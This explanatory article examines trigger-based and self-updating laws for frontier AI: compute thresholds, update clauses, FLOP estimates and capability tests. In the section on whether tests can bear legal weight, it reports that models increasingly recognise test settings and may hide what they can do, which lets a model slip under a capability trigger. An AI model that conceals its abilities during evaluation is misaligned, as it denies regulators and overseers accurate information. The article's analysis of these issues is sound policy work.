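# Trigger-based and self-updating statutes for frontier AI

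## The timing problem and the parts of a trigger-based law

A trigger-based statute imposes duties that apply only once a stated condition is met. In artificial intelligence (AI) statutes, the condition is usually that a developer has used more than a certain number of computing operations to train a model. The developer must then test the model, report on it or publish a safety plan. The condition is called the trigger, and the number is called the threshold. Some of these statutes also contain an update clause, which sets out who may change the threshold or propose a change, and by what procedure. The European Union, California and New York all have laws of this general type for frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

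The attraction of a trigger-based law is speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A legislator who starts on a bill today is therefore writing for models that nobody has built. A trigger lets that legislator settle the duty now and leave open the date it takes effect. The law's smaller parts determine whether this solves the problem of when to regulate or only passes it to a regulator or to the companies.

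### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car (retold in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 changing how people built and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have predicted the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol. Today everybody can see the trouble, but too many other things depend on the car. The difficulty of changing an established technology is partly technical and partly political. *Social Control of Technological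 Risks* describes the constituencies that grow up around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the AI version of the timing problem the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may turn out useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared if capabilities advance suddenly.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think his dilemma was insurmountable. He had little hope of better forecasting and instead advised making "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones that people can quickly recognize as mistakes and cheaply undo.

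A trigger-based law looks like an attempt to combine the advantages of acting early and of waiting. The legislature enacts the duty before a large industry has formed to oppose it, but the duty applies only later, when there is something to regulate. If the trigger condition is never met, no company bears the cost of complying. If it is met, nobody has to assemble a new majority against an industry that has since grown rich.

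*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives an unusually pure example of a trigger-based law. Its hypothetical act would fine anyone who exports, without authorization, the trained parameters of a model able to help amateurs engineer a pathogen. The act would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated tool can tell whether a model falls under it. The tool would have to be wrong no more than 1% of the time in either direction, cost at most $10,000 per evaluation, and be available to every firm on fair terms. The numbers are placeholders. The trigger is meant to delay the duty until compliance is cheap.

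The paper acknowledges that the law will come into force too late if models that can help with pathogens arrive before the tool does. The trigger tracks the cost of compliance, which is not guaranteed to fall before the danger arrives.

Croy's objection to Collingridge is more fundamental, and it also applies to triggers in general. Someone who cannot foresee a technology's harms cannot estimate the value of corrigibility either. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew there would be pollution to monitor. The drafter of a trigger has a similar problem, because they must decide in advance what officials will monitor. A drafter who chooses training compute (the total arithmetic used to train a model) is predicting that danger will come with large training runs. Croy did not conclude that control is hopeless, because he thought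 people could predict the effects of most technologies to some degree, though not with certainty.

A trigger seems useful because the drafter has to predict only what someone will be able to measure shortly before the harm, rather than what the harm will be and when it will come. This smaller forecast could still be wrong, so the law also has an update clause.

### Five decisions

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. Any law built on such a rule involves five decisions, but public debate tends to focus on what the value should be and neglect the other four.

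Drafters have to decide what to measure. Bommasani and colleagues list four families of candidates: properties of the developer, such as headcount; the cost of building the model, including training compute; properties of the finished model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities; and its impact, such as how many businesses use it. These become known at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it needs the figure for its budget. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and impact can be measured only after release. The measure therefore limits which duties the law can sensibly impose. For example, a duty to handle training data carefully makes little sense if a company learns that it is covered only after training has ended.

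Most risks rise gradually, so any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. For timing, that matters less than whether existing models already exceed the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found that, at the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, while no known model exceeded 10^26, the threshold then in use in the United States.

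A trigger also depends on who measures it. Developers measure their own training compute, and an outsider would need some way of monitoring their computers to check the figure. Outsiders can more easily repeat a test of a released model. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that when companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, many may decide that it doesn't.

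Trigger-based laws also differ in who declares that the threshold has been crossed. Under some laws nobody has to, and the duty applies as soon as the crossing happens. Under others an official must make a finding first. In the imagined pathogen act, for example, the finding is left to the "reasonable discretion" of the Secretary of Commerce. If the Secretary is slow, short of staff or under pressure, the duty may not take effect even though the condition has been met. The EU combines the two approaches. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, which can then accept or reject the developer's arguments for an exception (European Commission, 2025).

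Last comes the question of who may revise all this.

### Who may move the line

The options run from least to most delegated.

1. A new statute. The legislature changes the number itself. It gives nothing away, and it faces the original timing problem again at every change.
2. A recommendation. An agency studies the threshold and reports to the legislature, which may act on the report or ignore it. California's current law, SB 53, takes this route.
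3. Indexing. The statute contains a formula, and the threshold moves with it, as many money thresholds move with inflation.
4. An agency rule or, in the EU, a delegated act. The agency changes the threshold with legal effect, within limits that the legislature has set. The European Commission has this power, and under SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, a state agency would have had it from 2027.
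5. Designation. A regulator decides that a particular model or company is covered, whatever the number says. The Commission can do this as well.

Indexing doesn't fit neatly into this order, because it gives no official any discretion but the legislature still gives up direct control of the number. It is also unclear what an AI threshold should be indexed to. Pistillo and Villalobos record that a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough computing power to be expected to match what a 10^26 model could do in 2024. As training methods improve, reaching a given performance takes fewer operations each year, so the threshold, counted in operations, would have fallen without an amendment. A definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, works in the opposite direction. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, reports that it covers a model that outperforms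 every other model in wide deployment for at least 12 months, so the threshold rises as the field advances. A legislature that wants indexing has to decide whether to cover a fixed level of ability, however common it becomes, or only the most capable models of the time. Both approaches also require someone to run the benchmarks and agreement about which benchmarks count, so they still involve some judgement.

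Designation is the fastest way to cover a new model, but also the hardest for companies to plan around. A recent American example, Executive Order 14409, uses no numerical threshold. The order, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, directs agencies to use a classified benchmarking process to determine which systems count as "covered frontier models", based on their cyber capabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order does not define the term, and it asks companies to take part in a review before release but does not require them to. Officials therefore have nearly all the discretion over who is covered, though coverage triggers almost no duties.

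An update clause should be flexible as well as fast. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace the measure as well as adjust its value. An agency that can only raise a training compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations can correct for cheaper computing, but it can't address a dangerous model that needed little compute to train.

### Switching on is not updating

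A law is trigger-based if its duties start to apply when a condition comes true, and self-updating if the condition can change without a new statute. Many laws have only one of these properties. People sometimes call any law with a trigger "adaptive", which conflates the two.

The hypothetical pathogen act is triggered once and never updates, because no one has authority to change its error rates or price cap. A law could also update without ever being dormant, if it applied from its first day to every developer above an existing threshold and let an agency change that threshold each year.

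A fixed compute threshold is a common case of switching without updating. The number stays the same, though the law can seem to adapt because new models keep crossing it. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* estimates that training with 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million when that threshold first appeared in American policy in 2023, so only very well-funded companies could reach it. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold covers smaller and smaller firms. The drafters of SB 1047 tried to guard against this by adding a second condition, that training must also have cost more than $100 million. As prices fall, that sum buys more operations, so the effective threshold rises without any official having to act, which is a crude form of updating.

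### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with a decimal point. In these laws FLOP means a total, while the similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed.

A standard estimate needs two facts about a model, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies it to a dozen or so models:

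training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in its training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change in response takes about four more.

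Meta published both facts for the largest version of Llama 3.1. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This matches the total Meta gives. It is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and 38% of the American threshold of 10^26. With the same number of parameters, the model would have crossed the EU threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion.

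Data can matter as much as size in this formula, but even a large amount of data may not bring a small model up to either threshold. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama. Its total in *UberWeb* is 1.7 × 10^24, well under both thresholds. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and N counts only these active parameters, so a model can have a very large total number of parameters but use only modest training compute.

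A company can make this estimate with simple arithmetic before it buys any computer time, which is much of the measure's appeal to legislators. It is less clear how well the result tracks danger.

### Where 10^26 came from

The figure entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Relying on the Defense Production Act, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies developing "dual-use foundation models" report their training plans, their protection of the finished models against theft and the results of their safety tests. The text in the Federal Register (2023) defines such models by what they can do, so no company could have told from the definition whether it had to report. The definition covers models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such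 as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

So the order also set a numerical threshold for reporting and a way to change it. Commerce, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, was to define the technical conditions for reporting and then update them "as needed on a regular basis". Until Commerce had done so, the threshold would be 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

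Biden's order had both a trigger and a way to update it. The trigger was a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, more than any known model had used. Companies measured their own compute, and no official had to declare that a model had crossed the threshold. The drafters intended the number as a stopgap, and an agency could revise it by rule.

When the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule during Biden's term, it kept the threshold of 10^26 training operations from his executive order on AI. At the end of December 2024, no publicly known model exceeded that threshold. Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, which also ended Commerce's task of updating the threshold. A president can undo a predecessor's order in a day, which is one reason to put a trigger in a statute. California's SB 53 and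 New York's RAISE Act both use the same 10^26 threshold.

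## Training compute as the trigger

Legislators in the EU, California and New York all chose training compute as their trigger, using it as a proxy for what a model can do. Compute was a good proxy for several years but is now a weaker one, which complicates any attempt to revise a threshold.

### The case for compute

A regulator would ideally target dangerous abilities directly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, draws on work by Lennart Heim, Leonie Koessler and others to explain that this is hard because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training or even release, when somebody may already have misused or stolen it. Developers can estimate training compute beforehand, so a law based on it can attach duties to the training run itself, such as notifying the government before the run starts or guarding the half-trained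 model against theft.

Large training runs are also expensive. Belfield expected that governments could concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies, since no university or start-up could raise the money for a run at the frontier. Companies that can fund such a run can also afford the required paperwork, and the law doesn't cover smaller developers, so they need no separate exemption.

Compute has tracked ability fairly closely. OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as it used for GPT-2. The research group Epoch AI tested the relationship in reverse, by estimating models' training compute from their scores on standard tests. It took models whose compute it already knew, left each one out in turn and estimated that model's compute using data from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is small compared with the gap between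 GPT-2 and GPT-4, but it matters close to a threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is under the EU threshold, but Epoch's method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is over it.

Outsiders could in principle check a developer's compute total, because large runs happen in buildings full of chips that draw a great deal of power. Cloud providers already record how many chips a customer used and for how long. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of verifying the totals that companies report. The paper reports that chips able to count their own operations securely would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to spread.

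Belfield acknowledged that his proposals assumed more compute would remain the main source of better models. He wrote that they would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly.

### More ability from each operation

Algorithms have improved a great deal since then, and so has training data, which may matter more. A newsletter post from Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The comparison implies that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold each year. So developers can train increasingly capable models without crossing a fixed threshold.

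Reinforcement learning has further weakened the link between training compute and capability. A model first learns to predict text, in pretraining, and then attempts tasks in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. From late 2024, new reinforcement learning methods let them cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could match one that had taken $200 million and $2 million. This helps explain how OpenAI could release GPT-5 as its best model in August 2025 even though it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

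*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen text after pretraining, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

A law can count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but this only partly fixes training compute as a measure of ability, because each of those operations has added more ability than a pretraining operation. Epoch thought this difference would be temporary. Developers were expanding reinforcement learning so fast that it would soon make up a large share of total compute, and further gains would then again require more total compute.

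Compute used to answer questions is harder to fit into a training threshold. Caputo (2025) objected in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were writing rules around pretraining just as companies turned to "reasoning" at the time of use. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering and often does better if it works longer, but its training compute stays the same. Two users can therefore get quite different levels of ability from the same model, depending on how much computation they are willing to pay for.

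Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch's newsletter cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the compute. At the same ratio, a distilled copy of a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 3 × 10^24, which is below both the EU and American thresholds. DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for today's larger models. Developers usually distil a model to make it cheaper to run, but they could also do it to stay under a threshold.

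### Which operations count

A legislature can close part of this gap by specifying which compute counts toward the total. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A company that turns an existing model into a reasoning model must therefore add the new compute to the earlier total.

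SB 53's definition does not mention synthetic data, training material that another model has produced. New York's RAISE Act at first explicitly covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, training compute includes the compute used in all activities meant to improve a model before release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 follow the same principle, so a developer that uses one model to write training text for another has to add the operations used to write that text to the second model's total.

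This can change the total a lot. Suppose that a developer has Llama 3.1, with its 405 billion parameters, write 10 trillion tokens of text, and then trains a model with 8 billion parameters on them. Training the small model takes:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23

Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × (405 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 8.1 × 10^24

With the synthetic data included, the total is about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, eighteen times the figure for the small model's own training but still under the EU threshold of 10^25. If the developer also had to count the 3.8 × 10^25 operations Meta used to train Llama, the small model would be well over the threshold. Epoch AI raised the question of whether a teacher model's training should count but left it open. Counting it would cover distilled copies, but it would also cover many small developers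 who train models on a large model's output, most of whom cannot find out the teacher's total.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model somebody else has trained takes on a provider's duties for the modified model only if the modification uses more than one third of the original's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is instead one third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

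One third of Llama 3.1's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify Llama, more than the EU threshold for a new model, and still not become a provider under this test. The rule spares the many firms that make small adaptations, but it depends only on the relative size of the modification, not its effect. In Epoch's account of reinforcement learning, later training that used about 1% as much compute as pretraining could make up for a tenfold cut in pretraining compute. A modifier could therefore change a model's abilities considerably long before reaching one third. SB 53 has no such fraction and adds together the compute used for the original training run and the later modification.

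### How many models cross the threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The newest entries date from mid-2025. Only two models, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch labels the Claude figure speculative. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 entries as high-precision, and none of the nine is a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the companies that legislators most want to cover.

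Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that, if historical trends continue, there will be around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Epoch's conservative scenario, in which investment soon levels off, has 61 by 2030, and its aggressive scenario has 528. Epoch calculated the size of the largest training run in each future year from spending on chips, the computing power that a dollar buys and the length of the run. It assumed that other models would spread out below the largest one much as they had since 2010, drew models at random from that distribution and counted how many exceeded each threshold.

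These projections count new training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on V3, count as one. A law that treats each released version as a separate model would cover more models.

A second forecast from 2025 used the same database to model how each year's new models would be distributed by training compute, and again counted those above each threshold. Its medians for the end of 2028 were 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. Epoch did not highlight a figure for that date, but steady growth between its figures for 2027 and 2030 would give about 120 models above 10^26, so the two forecasts differ by much less than Epoch's own scenarios do. On the second forecast's medians, about half of the models above 10^25 would also be above 10^26, so raising the EU threshold tenfold would only halve the list.

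### Frontier models below 10^26

Both forecasts are about large training runs, whose number may not match the number of frontier models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish later said, on 4 December 2026, that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that he attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays his clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning.

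Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A training run of 10^26 operations cost only about $100 million even in 2023, so most of the money must go to other things, such as serving customers and running experiments. The usual estimates of a model's training compute leave these out.

McCandlish did not say which models were below the threshold or give a compute total for any of them. Since the claim covers only "most" models, the strongest could be above it. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's discussion, thinks Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, likely are. It is also unclear whether the totals include compute used for synthetic data or for training larger models that taught smaller ones. As the Llama example shows, including that compute could make a total many times larger.

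Even so, the statement is a reason to distrust outside estimates. McCandlish said that people generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and later considered a figure around a quarter of that. Epoch's method of inferring compute from test scores will also overestimate compute if a developer gets unusually good results from each operation.

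The disclosure also weakens the argument that cost keeps the number of frontier developers small. backslashN worries that international agreements built on monitoring large computing clusters will fail if developers no longer need such clusters to reach the frontier. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, repeating it would still take 10^26 operations. This is somewhat reassuring, but only until methods become more efficient again.

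The 10^26 threshold in the American laws already misses models at the frontier. Anthropic supported that number as a starting point but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026.

### Two opposite ways to keep a threshold current

Many people who want to lower the threshold, and many who want to raise it, say they want to keep it up to date. A legislature might set a threshold of 10^26 operations today and ask an agency to keep it up to date for three years.

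The agency might take this to mean that the law should go on covering the same level of ability, as the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have done. The threshold then has to fall as algorithms improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the rate, all of them near three- or fourfold a year. At threefold, the threshold after three years should be:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

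Or the agency might take it to mean that the law should go on covering only the largest training runs. These keep growing, so the threshold has to rise. If they grow 4.5-fold a year, close to the rate in Epoch's 2025 projection, it should be:

10^26 × 4.5^3 ≈ 9.1 × 10^27

The second answer is about 2,500 times the first, and more recent estimates widen the gap. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year when reinforcement learning and other later training are included. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models is growing fivefold a year.

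| What stays constant | Yearly rate | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | Compute needed falls 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Level of ability | Compute needed falls 10-fold | 10^23 |
| Coverage of the largest runs only | Compute used grows 4.5-fold | 9.1 × 10^27 |
| Coverage of the largest runs only | Compute used grows 5-fold | 1.25 × 10^28 |

With the newer rates, the gap is a factor of 125,000.

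The tenfold figure is very uncertain. The newsletter's 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so the threshold after three years could be anywhere between 1.25 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^20. That range is too wide for any agency to defend a precise number. In experiments the newsletter discusses, newer methods saved more compute in large runs than in small ones. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, part of the measured progress comes from training bigger models, and the compute needed for a given level of ability falls more slowly than tenfold a year.

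Progress in training efficiency may be speeding up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at 13 OpenAI models and found that their error in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs can also reduce that error, so this isn't a direct measure of efficiency. Still, it suggests that an agency should be wary of writing a past rate of progress into a formula.

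The growth of the largest runs is better known, but it could slow. Part of it has come from longer training runs, whose duration Epoch AI finds has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch expects this to stop around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the threshold after three years would be about 4.6 × 10^27. That is lower than the figure in the table but still far above 10^26.

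The two readings would produce very different laws. According to Epoch AI, at least 324 models were likely above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. A regulator who held ability constant could soon be responsible for many hundreds of models, some from small companies and universities. By contrast, Epoch's median projection for 2030 is only 11 notable models that year with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, few enough for a regulator to examine each closely.

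A legislature could reasonably let a compute threshold fall or rise over time, depending on its purpose. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is no safer because fifty other models can do the same, so a legislature that wants to prevent that harm has reason to let the threshold fall. A legislature that mainly wants early warning of new abilities should let the threshold rise, which will also require fewer inspectors. Belfield took the second view in 2024, describing the threshold as one that would rise over time. The Center for Data Innovation also wants to keep the category small, and objects that a definition meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. McCandlish objects that the same definition covers too little.

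A legislature that asks an agency to keep a compute threshold current, without saying what should stay constant, leaves the agency to decide what the threshold is meant to cover. The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold in light of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. If the aim is to cover a fixed level of ability, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware puts the same amount of compute within reach of more companies, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to cover only a few of them.

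Even if a legislature leaves the threshold at 10^26, it still has to choose between covering models above a fixed level of ability and covering only the largest training runs. After three years at the newer rates, that threshold would be a thousand times too high for the first goal and 125 times too low for the second.

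## Triggers based on capability, company size or spending

Training compute is a proxy for what worries legislators, such as what a model can do or how much its developer can build. A law could measure those things more directly, with duties that begin when a model passes a capability test or when its developer reaches a certain size or spends a certain amount. These triggers differ in how early anyone can know that the law applies, who holds the information, and how they can fail.

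### If-then commitments

The idea that a test result should trigger a safeguard comes from voluntary company policies. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, described these policies as promises that if a model has capability X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place, and will delay release or further development until it does. He helped develop the idea in 2023. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

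His main example is a model that can coach an amateur through making a weapon of mass destruction. The "tripwire" is the ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. He pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

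The promise appeals to people for the same reason a trigger-based statute does. People who expect the danger soon can support the promise because they expect it to produce safeguards soon, and those who think the danger will never arrive can support it because they expect it to require little more than testing. By September 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this kind.

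Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, reports that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its commitments in the past two years. Karnofsky thought regulators might be able to build on the tested parts of these policies after two years or so, which would be about now.

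Loose wording can also make it unclear whether a trigger has been met. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise made in 2020 to pause development if an AI "exhibits what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". The post argues that models have since done this or come close, so companies should pause. A company could reply that the behaviour appeared only in artificial experiments, and the promise doesn't specify whether those count.

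### What a statute has to add

To be enforceable, a capability trigger needs a named test, a pass mark, a tester and a deadline.

The choice of test can decide whether the law covers a model. Karnofsky's ideal experiment would give amateurs a real weapons project and compare those who had the model with those who didn't, but that is out of the question. Researchers could instead give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen, but this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the model over a chat service and turn the transcripts into automatic tests. Most testers in 2024 just asked the model questions about biology or chemistry.

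Such a quiz is deliberately easier than making a weapon. A model that does badly on it probably couldn't replace an expert adviser, but one that does well might still be useless in a laboratory. A statute that uses the quiz will therefore cover many harmless models, while one that waits for a laboratory trial may act too late. Karnofsky's compromise is to start the safeguards early, when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends a margin of safety, and points out that a capability threshold can contain an unstated decision about how much risk to accept.

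No test of dangerous AI capabilities is as settled as the tests used in some older laws. For example, Bommasani and colleagues note that US law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million. Chemists agree on what lead is and how to measure it, so a manufacturer and an inspector should get about the same result.

The tester could be the developer, a government body or an outside auditor. The statute must also specify when the test takes place, how soon the duties follow, and what happens if the tester is late.

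Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), supplies some of these missing details for cyber capabilities. It gave agencies 60 days to create the classified benchmarking process and put the Director of the National Security Agency in charge of determining the threshold. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order sets no deadline for the government's answer, and because the benchmark is classified, a developer may not be able to work out the answer itself.

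Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. But ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* alleges that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, officials are relying on pressure or powers outside the order.

Congress could put a capability trigger into a statute and let an agency define it. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, in consultation with companies. The agency would then choose the test and the score at which regulation begins.

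A statute could also define its trigger by the harm itself, without specifying a test for it. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico obtained, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. This threshold is very close to what legislators care about, but somebody has to forecast the deaths. Raman and colleagues warn that such estimates for rare catastrophes tend to give a very broad range instead of a clear cutoff. An official whose estimate ran from no deaths to thousands would still have to use judgement to decide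 whether the threshold was met.

### Whether tests can bear legal weight

Nobody can score a model's capabilities until there is something to test, and the developer usually learns the score first. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that timing poses a deeper problem because dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess.

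The result also depends on the tester's effort. A model that looks incapable may succeed once somebody words the task differently, trains it a little further or gives it better tools. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could ever completely rule out a dangerous capability. A test can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may have memorized similar problems and be unable to solve new ones.

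The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do. If its score then falls below a capability trigger, the law will not apply to a model it was meant to cover.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A statute that requires only one test, before release, has no safeguard against outdated results.

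They also propose four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the second is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Only the top level would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, so a regulator who relies on an audit still relies partly on the company's honesty.

Evidence is thinnest on self-improvement and loss of control. Evaluators can record whether a model breaks into a target system in a cyber test, but it is much less clear what they should measure when a model helps build its successor. A regulator could look at the share of research the model does, how much faster the research goes, or whether people still check the work. Each measure would put the threshold in a different place, and all of them require information from inside the company. In *Trust but Verify*,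 Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe recursive self-improvement as the point when AI fully automates AI research. They list it among the problems California has yet to respond to, and want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluations. A trigger set at full automation would be simple to state, but the process legislators wanted to catch early would already be well under way by then.

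Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* observes that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour. It describes the reports companies file under SB 53 as a way to gather information for better rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar point about all frontier AI laws. A law intended partly to identify dangerous capabilities should apply before those capabilities have been identified.

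They also think a capability trigger would discourage testing. A company that looks hard for dangerous abilities may find one and take on new duties, which it could avoid by not looking. The public relies heavily on companies' own research to learn about these risks, so the trigger could deprive it of information it needs.

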